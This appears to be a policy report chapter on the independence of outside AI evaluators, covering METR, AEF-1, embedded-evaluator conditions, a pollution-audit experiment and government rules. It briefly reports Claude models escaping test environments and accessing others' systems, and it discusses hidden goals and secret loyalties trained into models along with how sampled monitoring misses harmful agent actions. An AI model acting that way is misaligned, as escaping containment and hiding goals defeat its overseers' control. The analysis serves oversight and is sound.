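AI companies can also support an evaluator without giving it money. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens, the units of text they normally charge for. An evaluator that had to buy tokens would need a larger budget or would run fewer tests.

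### Access by invitation

Most outside evaluators have never seen a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). This is a serious gap for self-improving AI, because a company can use a model to build its successor long before releasing either.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who work inside a company but belong to another organization. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the assessors chosen but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

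Amodei compared embedded evaluators to government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, so the bank can't remove the supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

The power to choose evaluators can distort results even if every evaluator is honest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that outside assessments of AI currently come from vendors that the companies select. Suppose ten evaluators study a borderline model and five find the risk acceptable. If the company invites back four of those five and only one of the others, 80% of the next panel will tend to find such risks acceptable. The company has selected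 evaluators by their findings, much as an improvement loop selects agents by their scores.

### Permission to publish

METR's contract with Anthropic let the company redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Without the right to disclose redactions, METR could not have told readers that most of the best evidence was missing.

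The same kind of statement can also reassure readers. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Readers can therefore rely more on this report's published evidence than on the November assessment's, although METR wrote both.

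### Borrowed computing and AI analysts

METR's 2026 investigation at OpenAI depended on a computing allowance from the company and on AI models that analysed the material. Such an allowance limits what an evaluator can find. Suppose a company's agents have left a million records, 50 of which show dangerous behaviour, and the allowance is enough to analyse 10,000 chosen at random. The chance of missing all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

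AI analysts can search far more material than people could read. Like AI judges, though, they can share the agents' blind spots, and they need the same checks. An evaluator can depend less on the computing allowance by paying for some of its own computing.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum published its standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. The standard contains conditions for an independent evaluation and a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists model access, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal among its subjects.

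Two of its sections bear most directly on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes both in a critique of the standard:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer of the system "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. One of its items covers equity stakes. Another asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors.

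An evaluator that the developer controls fails the condition in section 2.2. Section 2.4 is about disclosure, so an evaluator with a conflict of interest can still comply with it by reporting the conflict, and readers are left to judge how serious the conflict is.

### The letter on embedded evaluators

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists five conditions, each of which leaves something to be settled in a contract.

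| Subject | What the signatories want | What a contract would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies, no other significant business with them, and no reward that depends on the findings | Whether a minority investment counts, and how much business is "significant" |
| Range of views | Several expert organizations, free to report where they disagree with one another or with company staff | Who chooses the organizations |
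| Transparency | Public findings and terms, limited non-disclosure agreements, and direct contact with the company's board | How long the company can keep evidence secret |
| Retaliation | Reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Whether the company must grant access again |
| Access | The same systems, data, tools and spaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and private conversations with employees | Who settles a dispute over access |

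The transparency condition might not have changed the November assessment much. The signatories would allow redactions to protect critical intellectual property interests, and Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. The signatories do want a "time-limited redaction process", but this could mean either that a company has, say, 30 days to request redactions or that the redactions themselves expire. Outsiders would eventually see the redacted evidence only if the redactions expire.

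None of the five conditions gives an evaluator power to stop a release. An embedded evaluator could read far more than before and run more tests, but the company would still decide what to do with the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Direct contact with the board gives findings some influence, because executives who want a release can't keep the findings to themselves.

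More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared, and Transluce later put the number above 200. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and other organizations that evaluate AI. Some of those organizations could gain work if companies accept the conditions. That is a reason to examine the conditions closely but not to dismiss them, because these organizations also know better than most people where access tends to fail.

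### Bak-Coleman's objection to the money

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry to count as independent. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust an evaluator of oil companies with similar ties.

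Bak-Coleman judges the donors' investments by METR's own policy on conflicts of interest. Under that policy, staff write down every conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable person from outside METR would trust the assessment materially less after reading the list. He thinks the investments would fail this test. People involved in the forum replied to his article by pointing him to AEF-1.

AEF-1 does not address this objection, because the control clause in section 2.2 applies to the developer and not to a donor who owns shares in the developer. Bak-Coleman adds in his second article that evaluators can follow AEF-1 without disclosing such holdings. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal profit, but if the charity keeps the shares, the amount it can give to evaluators still rises and falls with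 the value of AI companies.

Bak-Coleman's evidence is about how the field is structured, and he doesn't identify any finding that a donor changed. METR has reached conclusions that Anthropic can't have wanted. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a survey of model use whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk. In November, METR again publicly disagreed with Anthropic, over the company's early warning threshold.

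Those reviews make it hard to believe that METR just tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, but they can't show how METR would act if a finding threatened to halt a release worth billions of dollars. They also leave open how donors might influence evaluators. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. A donor who fears a catastrophe might welcome an alarming report, while a donor who owns shares in the company might prefer a reassuring one. Evaluators should therefore disclose their donors and any large investments those donors have in AI companies.

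### Jobs, competitors and future access

Bak-Coleman's second article examines AEF-1 itself. He is right that the item on employment covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract or has a job offer. He gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's report about OpenAI and three other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist leaves out the earlier job.

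The broader duty in section 2.4 could cover such cases, because a recent job or an offer is a potential conflict. In the most awkward example, one member of the team that assessed Anthropic in the autumn was in talks with the company about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, but it also disclosed the talks publicly, and those disclosures are Bak-Coleman's source. The broader duty matters because a less careful evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

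The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and also ask whether evaluators are in talks about a job with the company. This would have little downside, since it requires disclosure and would not bar former employees, who often know best where a company's weaknesses are. But anyone negotiating a job with the company should leave the evaluation, because they still have something to gain from the result.

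The text also supports the objection about competitors. Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals, so OpenAI could control an organization that evaluates Anthropic. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose a rival's equity stake. Bak-Coleman notes that in 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors. He adds that it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

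A rival's stake in an evaluator would tend to make it too harsh. Harshness is less dangerous to the public than leniency, but it can still mislead. The September letter goes further than AEF-1. Under it, no frontier AI company may own or govern an embedded evaluator, though a small investment might not count as either. Two American heart associations have a useful intermediate rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

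Bak-Coleman also thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator gives his shares in a company to his sister and then evaluates the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this. The general duty to disclose conflicts arguably would, but only if the evaluator recognizes the conflict and chooses to report it. Social ties are a practical concern in a field this small. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

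Disclosure is less effective when an evaluator depends on the company for future access. The evaluator may soften a report for fear of not being invited back, yet have no job, share or payment to declare. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. The September letter's protection against retaliation comes closer, but its examples are lawsuits and lost funding rather than lost access. The company could sign a contract, before the evaluator reports anything, that commits it to several years of access. The contract could let the company end access early only for a stated reason, such as a security breach, and have an outside arbitrator settle disputes.

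### Company testers and outside testers

Independence is the strongest argument for outside evaluators, but other things also affect how good a test is. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. An in-house red team can start on an unfinished model without negotiating a contract, look through the training records, and repeat its attack as soon as the engineers have a fix. Keeping the work in-house also means fewer people learn how to make the model do something dangerous.

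The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats a company's own tests as the foundation of evaluation. It describes outside assessments as a way, "where appropriate", to confirm the company's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the company lacks.

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organization Humane Intelligence, objects that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Chowdhury argued that this can bias the results and make them hard to apply outside the original test setting. Outsiders may also question assumptions that staff have stopped noticing, as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

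Embedding outside evaluators in the company answers part of the case for in-house evaluation, because they can start before release and sensitive data need not leave the company. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) emphasizes that access alone can't make a finding useful. Embedding also concentrates the work in a few organizations, each of which needs the company's consent. A large number of researchers without contracts will try attacks that four assessors would never think of.

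Outside researchers who look for flaws in a model take a legal risk. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a company can suspend these researchers' accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers commit not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules for reporting flaws, or suspend their accounts. Because criminals could also claim to be researchers, a company might let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies for this protection.

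The proposal resembles the protections that many software companies already offer to people who report security holes. Its weak point is that if the company decides what "good faith" means, it can withdraw the protection from a researcher whose results embarrass it. A law would let a court decide. Either version helps mainly with models the public can use. A safe harbor doesn't let anyone test an unreleased model that is helping to build its successor, so it can't replace embedded evaluators. The signatories of the September letter likewise want embedding to complement broader access for independent researchers.

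### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when an auditor's incentives change comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly emissions audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system on 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

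The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, and the others continued as before. The new system made several changes at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff returned to some plants and repeated the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
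4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Back-checks at plants in the old system showed that 59% exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while auditors had reported 7%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, which would bring the rate to around 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest people. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the plants that had polluted most.

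The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, while back-checks and accuracy pay encourage careful work. A reform that copied only the central pool might achieve much less.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system and today's AI evaluations both let the organization being examined choose the examiner. But the size of the effect in Gujarat can't be carried over to AI, because nobody has measured how often outside evaluators report that an AI system is safer than it is. If such false reports are rare, an 80% cut would make little difference.

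Random assignment also requires evaluators who can do each other's work. Any competent auditor can measure the smoke from a chimney, but Apollo Research specializes in models that covertly work against their developers, and a team that studies biological weapons couldn't take over that work. If four organizations can do a particular evaluation and conflicts of interest rule out two, only two remain to choose from at random, though this would still prevent the company from picking the more lenient one.

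Central payment is easier to copy. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, set up with help from the Frontier Model Forum, so that an evaluator's income wouldn't depend on one client. But the forum represents the companies under evaluation, and if it also controlled the fund, evaluators would still have reason to avoid offending the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. If the companies didn't run it, it would be closer to the system in Gujarat, particularly if it also assigned the evaluators.

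Back-checks work best when an evaluation produces scores, because a second evaluator can rerun a random sample of tests on the same version of the model and compare the results, provided it gets the same access as the first. A false report is much harder to catch when the result is a judgement. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence in its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Two honest evaluators could disagree about such evidence, and no measurement would show which was right. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about both the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

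The plants in Gujarat also had a reason to act on honest audits, because the regulator could punish them. A developer that voluntarily accepts embedded evaluators faces no penalty for ignoring their findings. More truthful reports on AI might inform the public without changing what companies do, unless governments make audits mandatory and attach consequences to the results.

Developers and evaluators could run a similar experiment on tests with a definite score. For each test, a lottery would decide whether the company or a pool chose and paid the evaluator, and a third party would repeat the test. If the false-report rates were as far apart as in Gujarat (29% and 6%), about 40 tests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More tests would be needed if errors cluster within companies or evaluators. The 75 system cards in the funding map already contain about twice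 that many outside evaluations.

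## What governments require and which tests they could own

Most of the measures that commit AI developers to outside checks are voluntary, so few evaluators have a regulator like Gujarat's behind them.

| Measure | Can a developer refuse? | Power it moves, and to whom | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes, but it must then comply with the EU's AI Act in another way | Write and query, to outside evaluators; read a report, to the EU's AI Office | Partly |
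| White House Accord (September 2026) | Yes | Read, to an auditor and a committee of the company's board | Yes, since it covers training |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No | Read summaries of risk assessments, to the state | Yes |
| California's SB 813 (September 2026) | Yes | None, unless the developer hires an auditor | Only if the developer asks for it |
| Illinois's AI safety law (July 2026) | No | Read, to an independent auditor once a year | Depends on the scope of the audit |
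| US executive order (June 2026) | Officially, yes | Query, to the government and some infrastructure operators | No, access is tied to a release |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, in addition to doing their own tests. There are two exceptions:

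1. For the risk in question, the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed, or safer.
2. The company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find one.

To use the first exception, a company has to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks. An improvement loop is meant to raise scores, so the models it produces should rarely qualify. But the company makes the comparison itself, and if both models score near the maximum on a benchmark, the scores could hide a real difference between them. The other exception is easier to abuse, because a company that offers evaluators poor terms may find that none accept. The AI Office could guard against this by asking to see the terms and the refusals.

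The European Commission can fine companies that break the Act and order them to restrict or withdraw a model, so it holds some of the power to decide whether a model stays on the market. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. Under the Code, companies are also expected to assess a model during development, but a model that is never sold and is used only to build its successor may fall outside the Act.

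### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers training. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives all their reports.

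Rules that apply before release matter because models have already caused trouble at that stage. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates that the companies agreed in December:

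| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, and they may start work a month before the standards exist. Each company also sets the standards it is tested against, although the auditor can read its evidence. Suppose a company's standard is to review a random 1% of its agents' actions. If the agents take 20 harmful actions, the review has only about an 18% chance of including any of them, yet an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as designed.

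The Accord creates no regulatory requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Avani Desai heads Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and technology. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) argues that the Accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks.

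Schellman sells AI assurance, as the article discloses, so it could gain from Desai's proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. The criticism is still right, because none of the Accord's four layers defines independence. The remedies need more caution, because accreditation modelled on financial auditing could exclude small research groups that know how to find hidden behaviour in a model but have never audited a company's accounts. Desai accepts that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. The signatories could fix part of the problem now by writing the AEF-1 conditions into their auditors' contracts.

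### State laws on audits

California's new law regulates AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. It requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors must be free from the control of the company they assess, but they may take payment from it at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. According to CalMatters, a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law from then on.

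Developers can still choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. SB 813 bans payment for a favourable result, but auditors can still hope that such a result will win them another contract. The bill also has no equivalent of Gujarat's random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements.

Earlier drafts of the law were stronger. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed amendments in August that removed a proposed state commission and the state's role in writing safety standards. Under an early version, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would also have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes the draft). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is probably an improvement, because that presumption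 would have made a lenient auditor more valuable to a developer.

An Illinois law signed in July requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). A yearly audit is slow compared with an improvement loop. The research agent AIDE², for example, proposed 99 rewrites of itself in eight days. An annual audit can still examine the rules and records of such a loop, but it will come long after most of the individual changes.

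An older California law, SB 53, applies more directly to self-improvement. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can read the summary, but the developer writes the assessment and decides what to do about it. An accurate summary can leave out how close a result is to a threshold, as Anthropic's August risk report showed.

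### Early access for the US government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. A month may be enough to find and fix some of the security holes a new model could exploit. But this early access does little to control self-improvement, because the company may have been using the model in its own research for months before the 30 days begin.

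The order also called for a framework for these reviews. The administration finished it by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies left out of the briefings might have to decide whether to take part without seeing the terms. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. The government could publish the rules on who may see a model, for how long and for what purpose without publishing the test items, so keeping the items secret doesn't justify withholding the rules.

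The scheme is also less voluntary than it looks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A developer aware of this may not feel free to refuse access, so the government has some power over releases even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

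### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments require much more of AI developers by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

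Unlike the 30 days of early access in the executive order, the wait applies before a model works on its successor, whether or not the company ever releases the model. It gives an evaluator time to use its existing powers but adds no new ones. Letting the government block training would be a larger change because it would take that decision away from the developer.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Fixed costs can have this effect by favoring large companies. If compulsory testing costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion but 10% for one with sales of $200 million. Large companies can also shape the tests, since they employ many of the people who understand them.

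The charge is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the plan is bad for the public. Blocking powers and waiting periods would restrict Anthropic too, and a rule limited to the most advanced developers would spare small ones. Whom the rule helps could depend on how the law defines "much stronger." If it means stronger than the best model anywhere, mainly the leading company would have to wait. If it means stronger than the same company's previous model, the rule would protect the leader, because a company that catches up in a single jump would have to wait even though the leader may already be using an equally strong model.

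Someone also has to measure the jump in capability that would trigger a waiting period. Anthropic and METR already disagree about whether Anthropic's models have crossed an early warning threshold, and a waiting period would make such disputes more consequential. The developer should therefore not own the test that determines whether it has to wait.

### Four possible owners for a test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer a way to match tests to the organizations that could write them. Their abstract promises nine criteria, but the text lists eight:

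| About the risk | About the method |
|---|---|
| How rare the necessary knowledge of the subject is | How much access to the model the test's authors need |
| Whether the work requires secret information | What the test costs to develop |
| How urgently anyone needs the test | What technical skill it takes |
| How much the authors' incentives favour preventing the harm | How easily others can verify that the test works |

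They apply the criteria in two steps, first ruling out organizations that lack the necessary knowledge, access, money or security clearance, then choosing among the rest by speed and independence. An organization with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could tell when its test doesn't work.

Thurnherr and colleagues focus on who writes a test. The test's owner also controls who can read, query and replace it, so secrecy and conflicts of interest matter for as long as the test is in use. The table compares four possible owners.

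| Owner | Expertise | Secrecy | Speed | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows its own models best | Outsiders see nothing, but its staff and agents might | Can start at once | Gains from a good score |
| Paid auditor | Strong on controls and records, less so on model behaviour | Contracts protect the items, but it may work for rivals too | Must first agree a scope and a fee | Wants the next contract |
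| Non-profit body | Often strong on model behaviour | Usually can't hold classified material | Flexible, but often has few staff | May depend on donors and on access |
| Public institute | Can draw on government weapons experts | Can hold classified material | Hiring and purchasing can be slow | Doesn't profit from a release, but faces political pressure |

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government body could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That would answer the usual objection that public institutes are slow.

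Whether it is faster depends on its staff. Suppose each of the five releases a major model every two months, and each evaluation takes one team four weeks. The institute would then run 30 evaluations a year, with an average of 30 × 4/52 ≈ 2.3 under way at any time. If the models arrived at random, more than three evaluations would overlap about 20% of the time, and an institute with three teams would fall behind. Testing internal models as well would add to the load. The Institute for Security and Technology was commenting on a plan that would let a developer release its model if CAISI, the government's testing centre, missed the deadline. A government could then weaken the test just by cutting CAISI's budget.

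### A coding benchmark

The criteria rule out almost nobody as the owner of a coding benchmark. The necessary skills are common, and the work requires neither classified information nor special access to the model. Outsiders can also verify the benchmark by running its tests on programs known to be right or wrong. Any of the four possible owners could write one, so the choice depends mainly on conflicts of interest.

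The developer should own the practice test because it needs to run the test thousands of times and change it quickly. A non-profit is a good owner for the hidden test. The developer can still pay for the hidden test on terms that avoid the problems of OpenAI's FrontierMath contract. A paid auditor could check that the non-profit followed its rules on access and corrections, which is closer to what auditors already do.

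A public institute has little to add as long as the benchmark only guides research. If a score has legal consequences, such as triggering Amodei's waiting period, a public body should set the threshold and control any change to it, because moving the threshold by a point could delay a company's research by up to three months. The non-profit could still write the items.

### A test for dangerous biological knowledge

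Thurnherr and colleagues reach different conclusions about who should develop two tests related to biological weapons. One test measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. They conclude that public institutes should develop this test themselves, because its developers may need classified information and extensive access to the model, including the freedom to try to break its safeguards.

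The other measures how much a model helps people with information that is already public. For this, they recommend that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to write their own tests that others can verify. They warn against exaggerating the need for security clearance, because much of this work can use harmless substitute tasks, such as asking a model to help fix a failed laboratory procedure.

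One method, the uplift study, compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. If 30% succeed without the model and 50% with it, the study needs about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such a study is too slow and expensive to repeat after every round of an improvement loop, so the owner could use a set of questions for routine checks and save uplift studies for large jumps in ability.

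The owner should also reveal less about the results than it would for a coding test, because detailed scores could show someone how to make a model more dangerous. A developer mostly needs to know whether the model passed and, if it failed, which safeguard to fix.

Running a classified test is difficult even for a public institute, since sending the questions to the company's servers would reveal them. The institute could run the model on its own secure machines, but then the company would have to trust the institute with the model's weights, which thieves and foreign governments would like to steal. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that outsiders could work on the company's servers, which protects the weights but is better suited to unclassified tests.

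A public institute can also help with tests it doesn't own. Thurnherr and colleagues propose that it negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators, so that they depend less on the companies' goodwill. It could also require companies to register their internal safety tests before running them, which would make selective reporting harder. The researchers prefer a variety of test owners partly because an institute that owned every important test could lose its funding in a single budget cut.

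### When the government has its own interests

A government isn't neutral, even though it doesn't earn money from a model's release. It may want its own country's companies to stay ahead, or want to use a model's hacking abilities before anyone fixes the security holes they reveal. It is also a customer of AI developers. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers, and that other parts of the executive branch control chip exports and can bring antitrust cases.

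Dillingham and colleagues worry most about secret loyalties, where someone has trained a model to favour a particular person or institution wherever it can. The executive branch has good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to itself, which it could pressure a developer to train into the model. A developer might even do this unasked, hoping for a contract or a quicker approval. Dillingham and colleagues don't claim that this has happened. Their argument, like Bak-Coleman's about donors, is about incentives.

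One proposal is a technical team that reports to Congress, with legal authority to test the models that government offices use. The team would not depend on the officials whose influence it was looking for. Congress has its own political interests, though, and its majority often belongs to the president's party. A fixed term for the team's director and a duty to publish its findings would help.

Because Congress moves slowly, Dillingham and colleagues also want independent researchers to start testing public models now. These researchers could detect open political bias by querying a model, but they would probably miss a well-hidden loyalty. In an experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, auditors searched for a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Auditors with access to the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not. The congressional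 team would therefore need a legal right to read the weights and training data as well as to query the model.

Institutes in different countries could also check one another. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in the countries where frontier developers are based might run critical tests for the others. If a British institute repeated some of CAISI's tests on the same version of a model, the US government would find it harder to hide a convenient result. This would work for coding and much of biology, but governments share their most secret weapons information with few allies, if any.
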